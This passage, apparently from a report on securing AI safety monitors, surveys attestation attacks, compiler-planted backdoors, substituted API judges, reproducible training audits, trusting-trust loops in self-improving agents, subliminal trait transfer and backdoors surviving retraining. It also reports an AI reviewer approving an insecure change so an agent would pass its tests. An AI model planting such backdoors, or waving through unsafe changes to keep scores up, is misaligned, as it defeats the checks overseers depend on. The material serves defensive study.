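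Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor can forge valid attestation reports.

The main remedy for the physical attacks so far is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and that some users have begun to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign the unique identifier of each of its processors. A verifier then compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds. The scheme assumes that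 attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so it would stop outsiders using a server they have tampered with at home, but not a technician in the data centre.

A genuine report can also come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, in which a client checked a legitimate server and then sent its encrypted data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

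Remote attestation is still worth having because it makes an attacker do much more than edit a file on a server, and it catches accidents such as a server that missed the last update. But if the people a developer worries about can open the server or control its hypervisor, a valid report from current hardware is only weak evidence that the approved monitor is running, and the developer should also control who has access to the machine.

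### From approved weights to a running program

A monitor may behave differently from the model that the developer tested even if the hardware is sound and the server has loaded exactly the approved weights. Before the model runs, a compiler usually turns it into instructions for a particular processor, merging and reordering arithmetic to save time. Computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c).

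*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares compiled classifiers with the originals. Strict equivalence requires the two to give identical scores for every input, while decision equivalence requires only identical labels. Nobody can test every input, so in practice engineers check that the labels agree on a sample. Chen and colleagues ran three widely used compilers on image classifiers, with 100 random inputs for each. The scores never matched exactly, but they differed by less than a millionth, and the labels always agreed.

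A test with 100 matching labels doesn't rule out a changed label on as many as 3% of all inputs, since a 3% change rate would still produce 100 matches about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Someone can also exploit the tiny differences deliberately. Chen and colleagues prepared six models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong with them. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the label on every ordinary test input stayed the same. The compilers were official and unmodified, so a developer could have verified genuine signatures on both the model and the compiler and still deployed a backdoored monitor.

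They also searched the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and for 31 of them found inputs whose label changed when the model was compiled. These inputs are weaker evidence of danger because nobody had planted them, and because the search looked for cases where the two highest scores were nearly tied, so any small disturbance could change the label. The results suggest that compilation alone can change a few of a guard model's borderline verdicts.

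The compiler may also be corrupt. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) used a modified compiler to insert a backdoor that was absent from both the training data and the weights. The backdoor worked every time it was triggered and had no effect on ordinary inputs. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a violent passage as harmless when the trigger was present. The text trigger did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so random testing would almost certainly have missed it. *ImpNet* concluded that no existing defence could reliably block the attack. The accompanying post on Light Blue Touchpaper, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, called for assured provenance of the whole chain, including the compiler.

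The developer should therefore test and measure the compiled program as well as the weights. Some serving systems compile the model each time a server starts, which can leave different servers with slightly different programs and no single hash to approve. It is safer to compile version 2 once for each type of processor, run the acceptance tests on that type of processor, and sign the compiled file. The servers then load this file instead of compiling their own, and its hash becomes part of *m*. Testing the compiled program, which is the one the servers run, would reveal broad changes caused by compilation but would still miss a rare trigger.

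### Judges rented through an API

A team that rents its judge from another company sends text to that company's API and gets back a verdict, so it has no model file to hash. Sharif, in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that signing model files doesn't cover a model's outputs, and that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. A provider could let customers attest its servers, as Meta does with Private Processing for WhatsApp, but SC Media listed that system among those vulnerable to diverted connections.

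If the judge's weights are public, the team can run a reference copy and compare the two statistically. A single pair of answers won't settle the matter, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same judge may pass an answer once and fail it the next time. The team instead sends each of several test items to both judges many times. Let pᵢ be the share of passes from the rented judge on item *i*, and qᵢ the share from the reference copy. The total difference is

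T = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

To see how large T would be by chance, the team pools the answers for each item, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates T again. It repeats this a thousand times. If the real T is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the two judges probably differ. With this threshold, the test will raise a false alarm about once in a hundred uses.

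The test should use borderline items, because an easy item that both judges always pass can't tell them apart. Suppose the reference copy passes a borderline item 50% of the time and a substitute passes it 60% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is easy to detect. If the API also returns the probability of each verdict, the team can compare those probabilities directly and needs far fewer requests. Copies of the same model give slightly different probabilities on different GPUs, so the team should first measure how much two known copies differ.

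Such a test can detect a different base model, heavy compression or a substantially rewritten prompt, but it can't identify which of these caused the difference. It is also much less sensitive when the provider uses the substitute only some of the time. If 5% of requests go to the substitute, the gap in the example shrinks from 0.10 to 0.005, and the team needs about 400 times as many answers to detect it as reliably. The test would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the verdicts on all the test items would be the same.

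A dishonest provider might also recognise the test items and send only those to the genuine model. The team can make this harder by drawing the items from its real work, sending them from its usual account and spreading them over time.

Many judges have secret weights, so the team has no reference copy. The team can instead save the judge's answers to a set of items on the day it approves the judge, and compare later answers with them. This would reveal a change since that day, but the team would still have to trust the provider about which model it approved. When a judge's decisions are important, that is a good reason to choose one whose weights the team can also run itself.

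## Did the declared data and code produce these weights?

Attestation can show that a server is running the approved version 2 of the guard model, but not whether an insider added 200 undeclared examples to the 50,000 that the engineers say they used. The most direct check on the engineers' account is for someone else to repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. Software developers check ordinary programs this way, but training rarely gives exactly the same result twice.

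### Reproducible builds

Most people install programs that someone else compiled, and few could tell whether the compiled file matches the published source code. The standard definition, from Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, is that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. A second person can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with the original's.

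Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, checks on a large scale whether its packages can be reproduced from their source code. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) describes a service that rebuilds packages under the recorded conditions of the original build. On 9 May 2026, it could reproduce 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3% of those that are the same for every type of processor. Another service, from the Reproducible Builds project, deliberately varies the conditions to find out what prevents reproduction, and it could reproduce 95.4% of packages for 64-bit PCs. The most common causes of failure are timestamps and file paths that end up inside the program. The same month, Debian's release team began to block new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible, although developers can ask for an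 exception (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*).

A match between the original program and a rebuilt copy shows that this source code produced the program, unless the rebuilder's tools have the same corruption as the original builder's. It doesn't show that the source code is good, and Levsen warns that insecure software stays insecure when built reproducibly. A match is stronger evidence when several independent people get it, and Levsen invited the audience to set up their own rebuilding services instead of trusting Levsen alone.

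Python packages, which most AI training code depends on, can be rebuilt exactly much less often than Debian's. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised a study in which Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues examined 12,180 popular PyPI releases. Two rebuilding tools produced exact copies of the published files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of them. When the researchers normalised the files before comparing them, they could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the published files.

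Rebuilding also gets harder with time. According to the same summary, Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They failed on 17%, mostly because a component the app needed was missing. A developer who may want to repeat a monitor's training in two years should therefore store the exact training software with the weights.

### Why the same training gives different weights

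A trained model's weights are like a compiled program. The source is the starting weights, the examples and the training code, and the build environment includes the GPUs. Much of the difficulty in reproducing the weights comes from the GPUs, because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding.

Double precision, a common number format, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only every second whole number, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. This gives

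(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

although both lines add up the same three numbers. Developers usually train models in less precise formats, where much smaller numbers cause the same problem. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, gave two NVIDIA GPUs a calculation that amounts to 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

Different types of GPU divide long sums among their parallel units differently, which can change the last digit of the result. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so these small differences can grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained a model on three types of GPU with the same software version, the same random seed and the software's deterministic settings switched on, and the results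 still diverged. Models that diverge this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers on individual inputs.

If a second team retrains version 2 from the declared data and code on different hardware, the hashes of the weights won't match, and the team can't tell from the hashes whether the cause was rounding or 200 undeclared training examples.

### Accepting a near match

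One response is to accept a rerun that comes close enough. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved weights at step *t*, and repeats the next *k* steps. If θ is what the trainer saved at the end of the interval and θ′ is what the verifier got, the verifier accepts the interval when

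‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ has to be large enough to allow for the differences that arise when the same training is run on different machines.

A dishonest trainer can use the same allowance. Srivastava and colleagues cite several later papers that showed how to forge these records so that a verifier accepts a training history that never took place. The method also needs a lot of storage. Lowering its error rate would require the trainer to save the weights at every step, which Srivastava and colleagues estimate takes over 140 times as much space as their own method.

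In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, which relies on models briefly overfitting the data they have just seen. The test resists several known forgeries, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that models may not always overfit in this way.

### Open-1B

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *Open-1B* that statistical checks like these could miss a backdoor, because planting one takes only a few examples. They work at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for training models on other people's machines. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and used 400 billion tokens of text.

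Training is deterministic if the same machine gives the same result every time, and reproducible if different machines also agree to the last bit. Ordinary training software offers only determinism. A library called RepOps adds reproducibility by performing every sum in one fixed order on every device, even where the hardware would be faster with another order. RepOps also removes smaller differences between devices. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other devices do the same.

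Random numbers must also match across devices. Each manufacturer supplies its own random number generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on different devices. RepOps instead uses a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*. A laptop can then produce the five-millionth random number of the run without producing the ones before it or knowing how many GPUs the original cluster had.

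The order of the training data usually also depends on the size of the cluster, because the software divides the text among the available GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues arranged all the text in one sequence of windows, numbered from 0, that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. If there are *R* GPUs, also numbered from 0, GPU *r* processes window *m* whenever *m* mod *R* = *r*. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes a window, but each step still uses the same text.

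At the end of a step, the cluster combines the corrections that 48 GPUs have calculated, also in a fixed order, first within each machine and then between machines. A replay on one device calculates the 48 GPUs' corrections one after another, adds them up in the order the cluster used, and updates the weights.

The cluster also hashed its data, weights, corrections and optimizer state (the running averages that control the size of each update) at every step. Donaghy and colleagues published these hashes with the data, the code and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the training from there and compares hashes. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, or about 22 minutes on a single H100. The whole run would take that GPU more than three and a half years, so they want many people to check different steps. They write that the run's single final hash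 proves how the model came about, but it does so only once auditors have checked every step.

The recipe has to include every intervention in the run. Open-1B's training skipped ten steps under an automatic rule for unstable batches, and a replay can apply the same rule. If an engineer had changed a setting by hand without recording it, the replay would fail from that step on, and an auditor couldn't tell carelessness from tampering.

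Exact reproducibility made training much slower. Compared with ordinary PyTorch, the standard training software, Open-1B's system was 6.8 times slower on one machine with eight GPUs and 5.2 times slower on six machines. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, which raised the six-machine slowdown to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues limited the slowdown by training most of the model with 8-bit numbers. With the usual 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. However, the 8-bit model predicted its training text slightly less well than a 16-bit version would have. Because of the expense, they used only a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scored lower on most benchmarks.

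Gensyn's RepOps library is proprietary, which weakens the audit. An auditor who replays a step with it confirms only that the library gives the same answer twice. If the library did something undeclared, it could do the same on the auditor's machine, and the hashes would match. An independent program that follows the same published conventions would be a much better check.

### Exact replay at lower cost

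Srivastava and colleagues had earlier found a way to get exact matches without forcing every device to add in the same order. The trainer calculates in a more precise format than the final weights need and rounds the results at regular points. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the true value is near the midpoint between two rounded values. Suppose the format allowed only whole numbers, and one GPU calculated 2.4999 where another calculated 2.5001. The first would round to 2 and the second to 3, and the two runs would no longer match.

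The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies the choice. The log has to leave out values that are very close to a rounded value. If the trainer had 2.9999 and rounded up to 3, an auditor with 3.0001 who also rounded up would get 4. In 2024 this method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the method requires the trainer to store the log and do more precise arithmetic.

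Badash and colleagues leave the work to the auditor, who uses their tool, Hawkeye, to imitate the trainer's GPU matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. The trainer runs its GPUs normally, at full speed, and only has to say which type they were. Badash and colleagues worked out how the chips calculate by giving them numbers whose results depend on the order of addition and the method of rounding. They found, for example, that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add sixteen products in two groups of eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once. Hawkeye matched the real chips in all of 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

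This approach is most attractive to developers who don't want to slow down training, but it is unfinished. Hawkeye reproduces matrix multiplication on some NVIDIA GPUs but cannot yet replay a whole model, because that also requires the exact details of operations such as attention. The calculation is also slow on an ordinary processor, though an auditor only has to do it once.

### Settling a dispute

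If a trainer and an auditor each complete the full run with an exact method and their final weights differ, one of them departed from the recipe. A third party can find out which one with far less work than repeating the whole run, using a procedure that Srivastava and colleagues borrowed from blockchain research.

Both parties hash their weights after every step. If they agree on the starting weights but disagree on the final ones, a third party, the judge, compares their hashes for the step halfway through. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The judge keeps halving the interval until it contains a single step, with matching hashes before it and different hashes after it. For a run of 100,000 steps this takes 17 comparisons, because 2¹⁷ is the first power of two above 100,000. The judge then replays that step to check whose result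 is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

Verde, published in 2025 by Arasu Arun and colleagues at Gensyn, continues the same search within the step until it finds the single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, that the parties disagree about. The judge then needs to repeat only that operation. Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a client who gives the same job to several companies, and the client gets the right result as long as at least one of them is honest.

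That condition matters for a monitor because if the same insider controls both runs, or both teams load the same altered data, the final hashes match and no dispute begins.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a second run. It shows mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it quickly without seeing the data. This would suit monitors well, because a developer can hardly publish the training examples for a biology guard model. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a small image classifier. At that speed, proving version 2's training, which processed 150,000 examples over three passes, would take about 143 days, even if the guard model were no bigger than the image classifier.

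A training machine could also produce a signed record of the code and data it loaded, but any weakness in the hardware that signs the record would weaken this evidence.

### How many steps to replay

When nobody can afford a second full run, an auditor can replay a random sample of steps. Suppose *m* of the *N* steps are false, meaning that the trainer did something other than what the recipe states, and the auditor replays *k* different steps. The chance of finding at least one false step is approximately

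1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

If 10 of 100,000 training steps are false, an auditor who replays 1,000 steps at random has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of catching at least one of them. The number of steps the auditor must replay for a 95% chance depends heavily on how many are false.

| False steps in 100,000 | Steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 300 |

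These figures assume that nobody replays the same step twice. If many volunteers choose steps at random without coordinating, as they might with Open-1B, some will replay the same steps, and together they will need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten false steps.

Open-1B has a checkpoint only for every hundred steps, so an auditor who wants to check step 4,150 must start at step 4,100 and replay the 50 steps that lead up to it. Checking whole blocks of a hundred seems more efficient, but a saboteur can exploit this by putting all the false steps in one block. An auditor who checks ten random blocks out of 1,000, or 1,000 steps in total, still has about a 9.6% chance of catching a false step if the ten false steps lie in ten different blocks, but only a 1% chance if they all lie in one. Saving every step would avoid the problem, but each Open-1B checkpoint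 takes about 16 gigabytes with its optimizer state, so all 80,957 would take about 1.3 million gigabytes.

Checking a sample of training steps is therefore likely to catch a trainer who departs from the recipe often, for example by training on much less data than agreed, but it can easily miss a saboteur who needs to alter only a few steps.

### What this costs for a guard model

Fortunately, a guard model's fine-tuning is small enough to repeat in full. Suppose version 2 has 8 billion weights and its examples average 500 tokens. Three passes over 50,000 examples come to 75 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is

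6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10⁷) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the fine-tuning takes about two and a half GPU-hours. Even if reproducible arithmetic made it 12 times slower, a full replay would take about 30 GPU-hours and cost around $100 at $3 an hour. By comparison, Open-1B's training took about 32,000 GPU-hours. For a frontier model, a fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $500 million, which few developers would accept for an audit.

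The developer can often avoid the slowdown too. If a second team inside the company uses the same type and number of GPUs and the same software versions, ordinary deterministic settings may be enough for an exact match. The engineers should first test this by training version 2 twice and comparing the hashes. Reproducibility across different hardware matters more when outsiders check the result, since they may not have the same machines.

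A full replay is worth the money because whether replaying a sample of steps would catch the 200 undeclared examples depends on how the insider arranged them. If they were scattered through all three passes, they would affect roughly 560 of the 4,700 steps, and 25 random replays would probably find one. If the insider packed them into seven batches and used each batch once, they would affect only seven steps. The auditor would then have to replay about 1,640 steps, a third of the run, for a 95% chance of finding one.

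The second team must also avoid copying its data from the folder that the engineers trained from. If that folder contains the 200 examples, the team will reproduce the tampered model exactly and report a match. Rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor in the same way. The developer should record the approved dataset's hash before training begins, and the second team should fetch the dataset from separate storage and check it against that hash. It should fetch and check version 1's weights the same way.

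Probes are even faster to retrain, often taking minutes once the activations are available. The second team should recompute those activations with the monitored model, because someone could have altered the stored copies. If a judge uses a general-purpose model, the developer wrote only the prompt, and no customer of the company that made the model can repeat its training.

### What a faithful replay leaves unchecked

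Replay checks whether the declared recipe produced version 2. If the declared dataset includes 200 deliberately false labels from the vendor, every honest replay will train on them and produce the same corrupted weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, though it lets people know where they could have come from. A replay also uses the declared random seed and data order, even if someone chose them to do harm.

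Replay still makes poisoned data easier to deal with. It shows that the recorded dataset is complete, so investigators know that whatever corrupted the model during fine-tuning must be in those 50,000 examples, the code or version 1. If they suspect a group of examples, they can remove it, repeat the training and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. If nobody can reproduce the run, the cause might be in data that was never recorded.

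The recipe can also go wrong before the dataset exists. When a company generates its examples from a constitution, as Anthropic does, the file used to generate them may differ from the document that reviewers read. Someone with access to the company's systems could change one sentence in the file but not in the document. An engineer could also forget to copy the final corrections, or a program could cut off the end of a long text. In all of these cases, a replay that starts from the finished examples would still match, so it would not detect the difference.

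To close this gap, the reviewers should sign the hash of the text they approved, and the program that generates the examples should reject any other text. The hash has to cover the text exactly as it reaches the generating model, after any templates have added to it or shortened it. The developer should also save the generating model's version, settings and random seed so that the second team can regenerate the same examples. The model may still have misapplied a rule, so some reviewers should read a sample of the examples to check whether they follow the constitution.

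The same gap exists for the vendor's labels. The developer may have approved one set of labelling guidelines while the annotators saw an older version or a summary written by their manager. The second team can rerun the model that produced 20,000 of version 2's labels. For the other 30,000, which people produced, the closest it can come to a rerun is to have new annotators relabel a sample using the approved guidelines.

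## Can a corrupted model pass its corruption on to the next monitor?

Replaying version 2's training cannot reveal corruption that came from version 1 or from the model that labelled 20,000 of the examples. Compilers have the same problem. Programmers build each new compiler with an older one, and a corrupted compiler can corrupt its successors even when their source code is clean. Trained models can also influence their successors, though less reliably, and sometimes without any attacker.

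### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to build the next one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) uses a harmless example to show that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept \v as the code for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler would reject source code that used \v, so they write the character's number, 11, in the source and compile it. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can replace the 11 in its source with \v and compile again. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

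Thompson's attack uses the same trick and has two parts. When the corrupted compiler recognises the source code of the login program, it adds code that accepts a password known to the attacker. When it recognises the source code of the compiler itself, it inserts both parts of the attack into the new compiler. The attacker compiles the malicious source once, installs the resulting compiler and deletes the malicious lines from the source.

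Write C(s) for the program that a compiler C produces from source s, and C\* for the corrupted compiler. Then

C\*(clean login source) = login program with a backdoor

C\*(clean compiler source) = C\*

The second line shows why clean source code doesn't help. The source contains nothing wrong for reviewers to find, but compiling it with C\* produces C\* again. Reproducible builds don't help either if everyone starts with a copy of C\*. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". The remedy is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler.

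According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson carried out this attack inside the organisation. Someone there noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor. While investigating, they rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which accidentally stopped the backdoor from passing to new versions.

### What plays the compiler's part

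Thompson's attack depends on a loop in which the corrupted compiler helps build its own successor. Several models involved in making a monitor could form a similar loop.

| Model in the compiler's role | What it contributes to version 2 | How corruption could reach version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The starting weights | Version 3 starts from version 2's weights |
| Labelling model | 20,000 labels, or whole training examples | Version 2 labels the next dataset |
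| Coding agent | The training code | The agent also rewrites its own tools |
| Grader | The scores that decide whether to release version 2 | Version 2 grades the candidates for version 3 |

A backdoor in a shared base model could do the widest damage. If a developer fine-tunes both the guard model and the monitored model from that base, the backdoor could affect both, and the guard model might overlook the behaviour it was supposed to catch.

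A model used only as a grader doesn't change version 2's weights, but it influences which weights the developer keeps. Suppose the engineers train ten candidates and choose the one that agrees most often with version 1. If version 1 has a blind spot for one kind of fraud, a candidate without that blind spot scores lower when it correctly flags that fraud.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

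In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested such a loop on three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each system has an agent attempt programming tasks, uses a language model to work out how the agent could do better, changes the agent's tools or instructions, and repeats the process with the changed agent. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so these experiments concern the software and instructions around a model, not its training.

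Roesner and Kohno acted as an attacker who controls only the practice tasks. Their poisoned tasks favoured code that skips a standard security check. They then tested the evolved agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks where the check should have stayed on. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the practice tasks always left it on, while the successfully poisoned agents always skipped it. Roesner and Kohno then let one poisoned agent from each system continue to evolve on other tasks.

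| System and language model | Unsafe answers after poisoning | After more evolution on clean tasks | On general security tasks | On tasks designed to undo the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

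The clean tasks had almost no effect because they neither rewarded nor penalised the unsafe habit. One of the general security tasks covered this exact weakness, but its wording often failed to trigger the habit, so the agents could pass without losing it. Only tasks written with knowledge of the poison helped much, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely.

The attack also failed in several cases. It worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of the system's internal prompts, which had steered the agent towards general improvements. Even then, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool but never used it, and one running on Sonnet 4.5 built tools that were safe by default. Most of the other weaknesses Roesner and Kohno tried, including a hidden backdoor, either rarely worked or did not get past preliminary tests.

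SICA's three language-model reviewers, which examine each proposed change, let the harmful instruction through. In one run, the agent described the instruction as a security problem and proposed a fix, but the reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer instructed to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, then blocked the next. A developer who relies on a judge to approve a monitor's training code could see similar lapses whenever the unsafe version scores better.

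Thompson's compiler reinserted its backdoor at every rebuild, whereas these agents kept theirs because nothing removed it. The agents' harmful instructions were also in plain language or code that a person could read, unlike a guard model's weights.

### Traits in unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through training data with no visible connection to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it generate data such as number sequences. They filtered out explicit references to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student acquired the teacher's preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. They found no such transfer between models that had started from different weights.

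A simplified version of their explanation runs as follows. Suppose teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and the teacher then moves a small distance d to θ₀ + d. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η depends on the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own move is

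d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. This argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for other reasons as well.

Tang and colleagues then tested how much the shared start matters. They used number sequences and small language models, mostly from the Pythia family, and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

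| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer thus doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was far weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between model families. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked tigers showed the preference in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training.

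Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it usually needed the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but 12.9% with no prompt. Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable safeguard, though, because Tang and colleagues did get transfer with it in a small Pythia model. The need for a matching prompt isn't reassuring either, because guard models are normally given the same template in training and in use.

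### Labels and scores

Version 2 learns from labels, which contain much less information than text but may still be enough to pass on corruption. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased judge passed traits to a neutral student just by choosing between answers, at one bit per choice. At that rate, the 20,000 labels from a model in the running example could carry up to 20,000 bits. In the main experiment, the researchers had access to the judge's exact probabilities. They did only preliminary work on judges that write out a verdict.

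A judge's scores can also pass its preferences on to the model it scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. The student learned only from its own text and these scores. In 17 of 48 set-ups, its preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The effects were small. As a guide, Kim and Choi give a shift of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. When they used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these dispositions also appeared in the student's answers.

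A developer might therefore choose a labelling model from a different family than version 1. This is a sensible precaution when the labelling model supplies only labels or text. It may help less when version 2 trains on the labelling model's full probabilities for each next token, a common way of copying a large model into a smaller one. With that method, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger in pairs that shared a model, and one preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

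None of this is direct evidence that a labelling model can pass on a blind spot for fraud, because most experiments used preferences for animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student often acquires traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's known flaw could miss a related one. Backdoors are a more direct concern, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which they passed from teacher to student subliminally.

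*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, so the paper leaves defence against backdoors to future work.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

Version 2 also inherits version 1's weights, so a backdoor in version 1 carries over if it survives the fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that they persisted through safety training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that training against the bad behaviour could even make a model better at recognising its trigger.

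Newer experiments show that backdoors vary widely in how well they survive retraining. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into coding models of three sizes, and at first it worked every time. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, it worked in 8% of tests on the model with 3 billion weights, 20% on the 7-billion model and 7% on the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards, then left these figures almost unchanged. Developers cannot count on this erosion, because Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares a backdoor for later training can raise its survival on the 7-billion model from 20% to 74%.

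Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted their backdoor earlier, in 0.1% of the pretraining text (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They then used clean data to train the models as coding agents. With one type of trigger, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts in a model with 4 billion weights and 13.1% in one with 0.6 billion. With a rarer type of trigger, the larger model's figure was 10.5%. These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per test.

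The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The backdoor had little effect right after pretraining and became active only when fine-tuning taught the model the format of its later tasks. Someone who tested the base model before building on it could easily have missed the backdoor.

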